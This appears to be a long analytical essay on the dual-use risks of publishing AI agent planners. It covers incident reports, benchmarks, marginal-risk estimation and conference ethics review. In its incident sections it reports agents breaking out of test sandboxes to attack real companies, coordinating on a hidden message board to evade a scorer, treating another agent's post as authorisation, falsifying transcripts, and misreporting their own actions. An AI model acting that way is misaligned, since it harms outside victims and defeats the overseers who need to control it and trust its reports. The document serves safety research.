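The ControlBench experiments are weak evidence about accidents. Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards, then had people select and revise them. Many tasks therefore resemble a malicious user's attempts to get around restrictions. The results are more useful for showing how restrictions fail. Agents often acknowledged a restriction, added cautious language and kept pursuing the forbidden objective. They failed 93% of the tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, and 90% or 91%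 with added safeguards, perhaps because each step of such work looks innocent.

Li and colleagues argue that people need a way to intervene for as long as alignment is imperfect or uncertain. This is their reply to the objection that better alignment will eventually make separate controls unnecessary, and it seems right. They concede that controls have drawbacks: blocked harmless actions, needless interruptions, extra engineering, new kinds of failure, and disputes over who may override the system. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting where the stakes are high.

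If a control layer wrongly interrupts one booking in fifty, and each interruption takes five minutes to clear, people would spend about 17 hours clearing them over 10,000 bookings. Preventing a single $900 mistake would justify that work only if people's time is worth about $54 an hour or less. Preventing a hospital's agent from leaking patient records would easily justify it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

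In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in an isolated environment and had to produce a working attack on a particular program. Some agents instead found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

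OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and agents' reasoning shows that they recognised it was out of scope. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could pass off cheating as a legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade, so the effort gained them nothing.

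Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work.

Better plan adherence might have prevented the break-in if the plan had specified what was allowed. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had moved from its original task to helping the "swarm", a form of goal drift. A scaffold that fixed the permitted steps would have ruled out posting messages or searching another company's systems. But the test was meant to discover what the models could devise, so nobody could have written all the steps in advance. Some agents also replaced part of the software that carried out their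 tool calls, so a scaffold they could modify might not have constrained them.

Making these agents adhere more closely to their goal could, by itself, have made the incident worse, because they rarely gave up when they should have. The difficulty score in PentestGPT v2 makes an agent drop an approach that keeps failing, but the agent then tries another, and in this incident the next approach was sometimes an attack on another company. A useful planner would also have needed the option to stop and report that the task couldn't be done. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for doing this.

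One agent did pause because its task didn't authorise harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Li and colleagues would call this a failure of authority. An agent that accepted permission only from its operator would have ignored the message.

A fully sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents planned. OpenAI had tried to build one, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service inside it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The ability to stop agents also helps only if people see a need to use it, and people missed chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board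 activity in late May, and on 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

The best evidence that instructions and scaffolding can control agents comes from a later OpenAI experiment. When OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and standing instructions from one of its commercial products, the tendency to break into out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls the result preliminary. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the scaffold and the instructions, so it is unknown whether better planning contributed. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked.

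### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment.

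| Model | What it did | What happened when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the systems were real, but never stopped for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that this might be a real attack, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
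| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Better plan adherence would probably have changed little, because the models had no relevant limit to follow. Anthropic had wrongly told them that they had no internet access and had set no boundaries on where they could look. A planner that held Opus 4.7 more firmly to its task might only have made it better at attacking the wrong company. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope. If so, the problem was a missing constraint, which a planner could not have enforced until someone wrote it.

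A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked its outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves the connection open, a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat a real website as fake, while an instruction to stay offline still applies. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, since agents faced with an impossible task tend to look for ways around it.

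In the same post, Anthropic revises its diagnosis. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do real harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic hasn't yet established whether the models knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. If they did, a clearer prompt might have helped less than the company first thought.

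Different training might have helped too. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that cheating in training caused the three real breaches. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three without changing the models or their plans.

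### A more persistent model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

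Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a difficult task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision to pause the release as a choice between greater persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions.

The two could conflict. Suppose the rail website rejects the office worker's login, and her agent finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and books the train through his account. The agent has spent less than $900, avoided flights and finished the job. An agent that gave up sooner would have told her about the problem, which is what she would have wanted. A test that measured only completed bookings would score the agent that used the password higher.

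Better adherence to her written constraints wouldn't have prevented this, because she never thought to forbid it. A software-enforced rule that the agent must get approval before using any new account would have. A similar rule might have contained some of GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions. It wouldn't have made the model's reports accurate, but a log outside the model's control would have let users check them. OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the regression, and the news reports give no figures, so it is unknown whether training for persistence was responsible.

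Tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that stating limits more clearly isn't always enough. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it continued after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In others, it identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

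These results weaken Anthropic's suggestion that a clear prompt would probably have been enough, though they come from a different company's model. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and some of the behaviour may reflect the model's awareness that it was in a simulation.

All of these cases come from tests on frontier models, mostly with safeguards removed. They show that capable agents can exceed their limits, but they provide little evidence of how often an office worker's agent books the wrong ticket, which is the kind of accident a planner can best prevent. The defence of publishing planners would be stronger if it relied less on break-ins and more on measurements of everyday mistakes.

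### Refusals, monitoring and account bans

Some people accept that a planner could help a fraudster but think refusals, monitoring and account bans will stop him. On this view, researchers can improve planners without worrying much about misuse.

The recent incidents give this claim some support. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three cases. OpenAI tested its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions, on records from the Hugging Face incident, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But these are the companies' assessments of their own products. OpenAI's claim about the alert probably overstates what a monitor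 would have caught at the time, because it concerns the current system and because OpenAI had refined the monitors for its investigation using knowledge of what the agents did.

Monitoring can also detect a problem without stopping it, which leaves a capable agent time to do a great deal. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

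Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

Refusals aren't fully independent of the planner. GTG-1002 avoided them partly by splitting its operation into harmless-looking tasks, and a planner that splits up work for ordinary reasons could have the same effect. A provider can respond by monitoring the whole run instead of each request separately, but if an operator spreads the tasks across several providers, each provider sees only some of them.

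The claim is weakest where the operator runs an open-weight model on his own machines, since no provider can intervene and he can alter the model to refuse less. The main protection for potential victims is that such a model may be less capable. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of the models in the Hugging Face incident soon, though it gives no date or figures. Until they do, a good planner could be especially valuable to this operator, because scaffolds can make up for some of a weaker model's faults.

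Limits on who may use a hosted model can fail too. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models after a chain of breaches at other companies. A provider can at least cut off unauthorized users once it notices them.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The last claim is that publication helps defenders as much as attackers. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because an agent that tests a company's systems for weaknesses can help the company fix them or help an intruder break in. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities with help from Claude Mythos, though it adds that other models might also have found them. OpenAI recommends that organisations use their own agents to attack their systems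 continuously and check that the defences still hold.

Defenders have one lasting advantage, because a flaw they fix stays fixed against every attacker. But OpenAI notes that ordinary software changes often open new gaps by accident. Defenders therefore have to keep testing, which makes dependable agents valuable to them for years.

Much depends on who adopts the planner first. If criminals start using it within a month and the average hospital takes a year, the planner favours the criminals for eleven months. Anthropic's incidents suggest that many organisations would be slow. Claude entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Claude had used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so these organisations needed routine checks rather than a sophisticated planning agent to protect themselves,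 though an agent could do those checks cheaply if they had one. Automated defences did work in one case, when the public registry hosting Mythos 5's malicious package removed it after about an hour, although 15 systems had run it by then.

A provider can give defenders a head start by offering them a model before its general release. A public paper reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, but researchers could hold back the code for a few months while defenders try it. That would be worth considering for a planner designed for penetration testing. It makes less sense for one designed to book trips, since the delay would mostly affect ordinary users.

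Outside cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often don't do the same work. A planner that helps a fraudster keep a story consistent over forty messages doesn't help the target see through it. The target's bank might use agents to trace suspicious payments, and a better planner could improve them, but the target benefits only if the bank has adopted one and it catches the payment in time.

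## Estimating how much risk one paper adds

Marginal uplift puts a number on part of what one paper adds to the harm people can already do:

marginal uplift = success on harmful tasks with the new method − success with the best method already available

Suppose the fraudster's agent completes 30% of a set of harmful tasks with no planner, 42% with a planner anyone can download, and 45% with the new paper's planner. The paper adds 3 percentage points. The gain over using no planner is 15 points, but the fraudster could already get 12 of those from the downloadable planner.

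Uneven gains like these are plausible. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes as a hypothesis to test that the first few scaffold components raise success steeply and later ones add little.

What counts as already available depends on the person. If a fraudster can't get the old planner to run but can install the new one with a single command, the paper gives him 15 points. If he can't run either, it gives him nothing. Easy-to-use code can therefore matter more than a better algorithm.

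The risk from a given uplift also depends on how many attempts are made, how many of them other defences stop, and how much harm each success does. If fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, an uplift of 3 percentage points means 300 more completed attempts, but only 30 more successful frauds if other defences stop nine in ten. The same uplift would be far more serious for attacks on hospitals.

### Six steps for marginal risk

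Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a six-step framework for judging how much open-weight models add to the risk of misuse. The framework transfers fairly easily to planners, because nobody can recall code or weights once they are published. The table applies it to a general-purpose planner and the threat of fraud.

| Step | Applied to the planner |
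|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A small group uses an agent to deceive people over long message exchanges. It has one programmer and little money. |
| Existing risk without the new release | People already run such frauds by hand, with scripts, and with agents that use older planners. |
| Existing defences | Model refusals, account bans, spam filters, payment checks and suspicious victims. |
| Evidence of marginal risk | The uplift over the best planner this group can already run, and any defence the new planner weakens. |
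| Ease of defending against the new risk | Providers could monitor whole conversations and banks could delay unusual payments. Neither can change the group's own copy of the planner. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Which model the group uses, how many attempts it makes, and how quickly models and defences improve. |

Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person and the defences were poor. They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies hadn't shown an added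 risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

The baseline can be another form of release instead of the world as it is. For example, a reviewer could compare releasing the planner's code with releasing only the paper, or with offering the planner as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted option is safe, because its safeguards may fail too.

The framework leaves out the benefits of release, so a reviewer has to weigh accident prevention separately. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

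### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Publishing a planner can help defenders as well as attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors that determine which side gains more. For attackers, the factors apply to a planner as follows:

- **Independent discovery.** A state can write its own planner. The small fraud group probably can't.
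- **Sharing among attackers.** One capable criminal could package the planner and sell it to many others.
- **Attention to research.** Few fraudsters read conference papers, but more of them might find a popular code repository.
- **Sufficiency.** The planner isn't enough by itself. The group also needs a model, accounts, and a way to receive money.
- **Transferability.** Some defensive knowledge is hard to turn into an attack. A purpose-agnostic planner needs almost no conversion.

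Defenders can also discover or copthe planner, but it helps them only if they have a use for it. They can learn of a danger from a paper, though most banks already know that agents can write persuasive messages. A paper can also attract people to work on a solution, though one about booking trips is unlikely to. Defenders also need an effective solution that people will adopt. A bank can introduce payment checks for all its customers at once, but there is no comparable fix for people's tendency to believe a consistent story.

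Shevlane and Dafoe think this last problem is common in AI. They describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice by phone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, so society can't easily give it up. By contrast, a company can often fix a software flaw in weeks and send the fix to every user. They tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. By these factors, a planner paper would help attackers more than defenders in fraud, but the balance is closer in software security.

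The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the research but not to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe describe them as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. An idea in a paper mainly helps strong engineers, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who can't pay for training.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of the uplift calculation. They count what attackers could discover for themselves, but they don't think researchers should excuse a publication because it adds only a little to earlier papers, or because another group would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five papers each add 3 percentage points, five reviewers can each approve a small risk while the fraudster's success rate rises from 30% to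 45%. Technical weaknesses that limit misuse also tend not to last. When OpenAI partly withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some critics argued that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but research soon began to make generated text easier to steer.

Both numbers are useful. Withholding this paper would prevent roughly the 3 points, while restraint across the whole field might prevent the 15 points. The larger figure is probably too high for planners, since companies would keep building them even if academics stopped.

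### Measuring uplift

An experiment should run the same model without a planner, with the best existing planner, and with the new one. Each version attempts harmful tasks in a sandbox (an environment cut off from real systems) and harmless tasks that require similar steps. The tools, budget and time limit stay the same throughout.

Other parts of the scaffold can confound the result, as they did in the CheckMate tests, where the planner came with its own library of actions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) avoids this by switching planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation on and off separately, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A group interested only in planning could test four combinations by switching the planner and memory on and off.

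The researchers also need to separate refusal from competence. If r is the share of tasks the agent refuses and c is the share it completes among those it attempts, overall success is

S = (1 − r) × c

The invented figures from earlier could arise like this:

| Version | Refused | Completed when attempted | Completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Existing planner | 40% | 70% | 42% |
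| New planner | 40% | 75% | 45% |

For a fraudster whose model never refuses, the new planner raises the success rate by 5 points instead of 3. If the new planner also made the model state its intentions more clearly, and refusals rose to 50%, overall success would drop to 37.5%. The planner would then appear to reduce risk, even though it would still help anyone using a model that doesn't refuse. The tasks a model refuses may be easier or harder than the rest, so researchers should compare competence on tasks that no version refused.

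### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with most of this structure. It has 110 harmful tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variations in wording and detail bring the total to 440. Each task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The agent has 104 tools and needs two to eight of them for each task. The tools are simulated, so the agent never sends a real email, for example.

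People wrote the tasks and scoring rules. Code checks most conditions, such as whether the agent used the tools in the right order, and a language model judges only narrow points of meaning. An agent can get partial credit. A separate judge checks every message for refusals, because an agent sometimes refuses only after it has used several tools.

In the original tests, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of requests and had a harm score of 82.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and had a harm score of 13.5%. These models are long out of date, but their results show that a low harm score doesn't mean an agent is incapable. When the researchers got around Claude's refusals, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it attempted and 82% on the harmless ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84.2% and 89.9%. If newer models also score similarly on both kinds of task, a planner's effect on matched harmless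 tasks is a fairly good estimate of its effect on harmful tasks that an agent doesn't refuse.

A small change to the scaffold also affected refusals. When Andriushchenko and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to alternate between reasoning and acting, its refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and its harm score fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. The added refusals probably explain most of the fall, which a reader who saw only the harm scores could mistake for a loss of competence.

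A planner could fix some of the errors they found. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of two models they compared, often used tools at the same time when one depended on the other's result. It also sometimes used a tool only once when the task required using it several times, such as messaging everyone on a list.

As it stands, though, AgentHarm would be a poor test of a new planner. Planners help most on long tasks, but AgentHarm's tasks use only 3.5 different tools on average. Its scoring also depends on its own tools, which makes the benchmark hard to use with some outside scaffolds.

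### Newer tests of harmful tasks

Later benchmarks use more realistic settings. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tests agents that operate a computer on 104 harmful tasks in a sandbox and checks the results with fixed rules. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several others. In Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases, none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. In SafePro, which covers 51 occupations, most models behaved unsafely about half the time or more, and safety instructions reduced this by only 5–10%.

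Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents on real phones with commercial apps. Five agents attempted 50 tasks that would break Chinese regulations, including fraud and harassment, and completed 68.8% on average. The average hides large differences:

| Agent | Completed | Refused | Failed in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 96% | 0% | 4% |
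| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% | 18% |

Gemini completed every task it didn't refuse, so no planner could have made it more competent on this test. An experiment on planners would need harder tasks, or it would find no uplift only because the agents could not score any higher. GUI-Owl, a small model that never refused, had more room to improve.

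Sun and colleagues also tried a test that needed fewer resources. It used 144 recorded runs and required the agent to choose the recorded action at every step. The test identified refusals fairly well, but it often marked agents as failing when they had completed the task on a real phone by another route. That would be a serious problem for testing planners, because a better planner might well choose a different route.

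A model can also appear safe because it does less. In *SEAM* (2026), the harm emerges only when the agent combines information from several screens, and isn't visible in the request or on any one screen. The researchers tested 17 configurations of 11 models. The proprietary models that avoided the harm did so largely by acting less, which the harmless versions of the tasks help to show.

These benchmarks mainly compare models, so researchers would have to add a comparison between planners. They should use several models, because the same scaffold can affect different models very differently. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a scaffold with explicit planning roughly doubled the success of weaker models on the easiest harmless computer tasks. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy on general-assistant questions by up to 28 points.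 The strongest Anthropic model in the study gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The shrinking advantage of scaffolds in hacking tests therefore may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

### How large the test must be

Small uplifts are hard to measure. With independent runs and the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of runs needed for each planner is about

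n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing 42% from 45% takes about 4,300 runs with each planner, while distinguishing 30% from 45% takes about 160. If each planner made one attempt at 110 tasks, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points either way. A measured gain of 3 points could then come from a planner that adds 15 points or from one that makes the agent worse. Giving both planners the same tasks narrows the margin. Repeating those tasks also helps, but usually less than adding new ones.

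Failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the difference is small. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) therefore declared in advance that a difference within 2 points would count as equivalent. The study compared six models with and without three scaffolds on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and flattery, using 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds had average effects within the margin. A planner's developers could use a wider margin, such as 5 points, and check whether the top of their estimated range for the difference falls below it.

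Averages can still mislead, because the same scaffold can affect models in opposite ways. The third scaffold, which divided each question among several workers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On the flattery test, it made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better.

Gringras also found that using keywords to identify refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Sun and colleagues did use keywords, and a manual check of 200 cases found no mistakes. Their agents had to end each run with a message explaining why they had stopped, which probably made refusals easier to recognise. Other researchers should check a sample by hand before relying on keywords.

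### Does a control score only measure capability?

If developers defend a planner by citing a better score on a controllability benchmark, that score might mostly reflect how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many safety benchmarks for this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They first collected models' scores on a set of ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark,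 which compares how the two measures rank the models:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [m(m² − 1)]

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and this version assumes no ties. As an example, five invented models are ranked 1 to 5 from least to most capable. If their ranks for plan adherence are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. If their ranks for respecting a provider's limits are 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1, the squared differences add up to 30 and ρ is −0.5. On these figures, plan adherence would improve with ordinary progress in models, while respect for limits would tend to get worse. A real test would need far more than five models.

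Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | How well answers satisfy users | 78.7% |
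| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Plan adherence will probably correlate strongly with capability, as MT-Bench does, because both reward giving users what they asked for. A benchmark that measures whether agents stay within binding limits might not correlate as strongly. But Ren and colleagues found that arguments like these predict correlations badly, so anyone who publishes a controllability benchmark should calculate its correlation with capability. The correlations they reported come from 2024 models and need updating.

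A high correlation means that the score is weak evidence of a special contribution to safety, but the property can still be valuable. An agent that remembers the office worker's budget is useful to her whether the improvement came from a planner or a newer model. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark is good.

The correlation describes a benchmark across many models, so judging one planner also requires testing the same model with and without it. Suppose the planner raises success on harmless tasks from 50% to 70%, while the agent respects a provider's limits 60% of the time with or without it. The developers have made the agent more capable and perhaps prevented some accidents, but they haven't shown any protection against misuse. Ren and colleagues support such comparisons but warn that later researchers often stop holding the model constant, especially once a benchmark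 becomes popular.

### Hazards, cost and attackers who adapt

Testing agents on harmful tasks can itself do harm. Simulated tools remove most of the danger but are less realistic. Sun and colleagues instead used real phones and had a person approve every action and block the final harmful step, such as sending an abusive comment. They also report that agents paid for regulated goods, so the blocking apparently had exceptions. Few planner studies could justify that risk, because a test in a simulated shop would measure almost the same planning ability.

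Criminals can also learn from published results which combination of model and planner works best. Researchers can release overall scores and keep the most sensitive tasks private. Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 30% of their tasks, mainly so that future models couldn't train on them.

People's time may be a larger expense than model fees. The most expensive agent in Sun and colleagues' study cost about $0.22 per task, so 4,300 runs with each of two planners would cost about $1,850. Long tasks and planners that make extra calls would cost more. People also have to write the tasks, check the scores and, on real devices, approve each step and reset the apps between runs. Two students could use an existing benchmark or test only harmless tasks, and ask a better-equipped institute to run the harmful ones if the results were worrying.

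Attackers can adapt the planner to their own tasks, so a test with default settings may underestimate its value to them. But developers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the older one, which makes the uplift look too large. Giving both planners the same tuning budget reduces the second error. It is unclear whether the two errors cancel out.

Estimates also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for automated vulnerability searches dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models. They explicitly assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That estimate needs redoing because the agents at OpenAI found and exploited unknown flaws in 2026. A planner's uplift could fall if a stronger model no longer needs it, or rise if a stronger model is the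 first that can use it well. An estimate should therefore name the model versions and the test date.

### When a reasoned judgement is enough

Most planner papers don't need an experiment on harmful tasks. The developers have usually measured the planner on harmless tasks, and the AgentHarm results suggest that gains there carry over to harmful tasks when the agent doesn't refuse. If the new planner beats the best public one by 2 points on long office tasks, and the code is no easier to use, a few paragraphs following Kapoor and colleagues' six steps should be enough. The developers also need to consider whether the planner changes how often the agent refuses, since tests on harmless tasks won't show that. They can look for a large change by running a small trial with simulated tools.

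An experiment is more useful when its result could change what the researchers release. This is most likely when the planner performs much better than existing methods on long tasks, works with open-weight models, and comes with code a novice could run. A planner built for penetration testing deserves closer attention even if the improvement is modest, because its tasks are already close to what an attacker would do.

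Judgement can also be enough to justify caution. If a planner doubles an open-weight agent's success rate at breaking into test networks, the developers don't need to try it on a real network before deciding to delay the code's release.

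## How conferences and institutions review dual-use risk

If the university group submits its paper on the travel planner to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, that may be the first time anyone outside the group asks about misuse. By then the planner already works, and the group may have put the paper online months earlier, since NeurIPS accepts papers that are already public as preprints. Rejecting the paper therefore wouldn't keep the planner from a fraudster, but reviewers can still influence what the paper says about misuse and what the group releases with it.

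### The authors' checklist

In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) requires every submission to include a completed checklist. Authors don't have to write a section called "broader impacts", but they should consider how their work could harm society, and they can discuss this anywhere in the paper. Any discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit.

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) includes its completed NeurIPS checklist, along with the conference's guidance on each question. Two of the sixteen questions deal directly with misuse. They ask whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and whether it describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a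 reason.

For the first question, NeurIPS asks authors to consider three situations: the technology works correctly and still does harm, it gives wrong results, or someone misuses it. These cover both the wrong hotel booking and the fraud. An honest answer for the planner would be that it makes the wrong booking less likely but might make the fraud easier.

NeurIPS expects authors to point out a negative application of their work if there is a "direct path" to it, but not to list every conceivable harm. For example, better image generators can produce deepfakes, so a paper on image generation should mention them. A general method for training neural networks could also help someone build a deepfake generator faster, but its authors don't need to say so.

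The planner's link to harm is more direct than the training method's, because it can help with a fraud as soon as someone gives it a new goal, but less direct than the image generator's, because a language model writes the messages. The group's own experiments are probably the best guide to whether the paper should discuss misuse. If they include long conversations with simulated customers, or attacks on test networks, the risk is direct enough to mention. If the group tested the planner only on block-stacking puzzles, "not applicable" would be easier to defend.

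The NeurIPS Code of Ethics is stricter. Under it, researchers should say whether their approach could help people deceive others in ways that lead to theft, fraud or harassment, with no exception for indirect paths. The group should therefore mention the fraudster whatever its experiments covered. The code also prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Taken literally, this would rule out the planner and most general-purpose software, so the chairs presumably apply it only to work much more closely connected to crime.

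The safeguards question, by contrast, is too narrow for planners. It covers models and data, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A planner released as ordinary code is neither, so the group releasing it could answer "not applicable" even though the code may be what a fraudster most wants. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues gave this answer, saying they were releasing no high-risk models or scraped data, but elsewhere in the checklist they promised to release their code. Their software designs laser pulses, but a group releasing a planner could use the same reasoning.

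NeurIPS encourages authors to release code so that others can check their results, but it doesn't reject papers simply for leaving code out unless the code is central to the contribution. Researchers could therefore publish a paper and hold back the code for a few months, as long as the paper explained the method well enough for others to reproduce the results. This would slow a small fraud group more than it would a strong engineer.

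### The reviewer's flag

Technical reviewers at NeurIPS judge a paper's ethics as well as its science. On the review form, they assess whether the authors have adequately addressed the work's limitations and implications. A paper with unaddressed ethical considerations can receive the lowest score, 1 out of 6, and is not supposed to receive a 5 or 6. However, NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm, and says that answering "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

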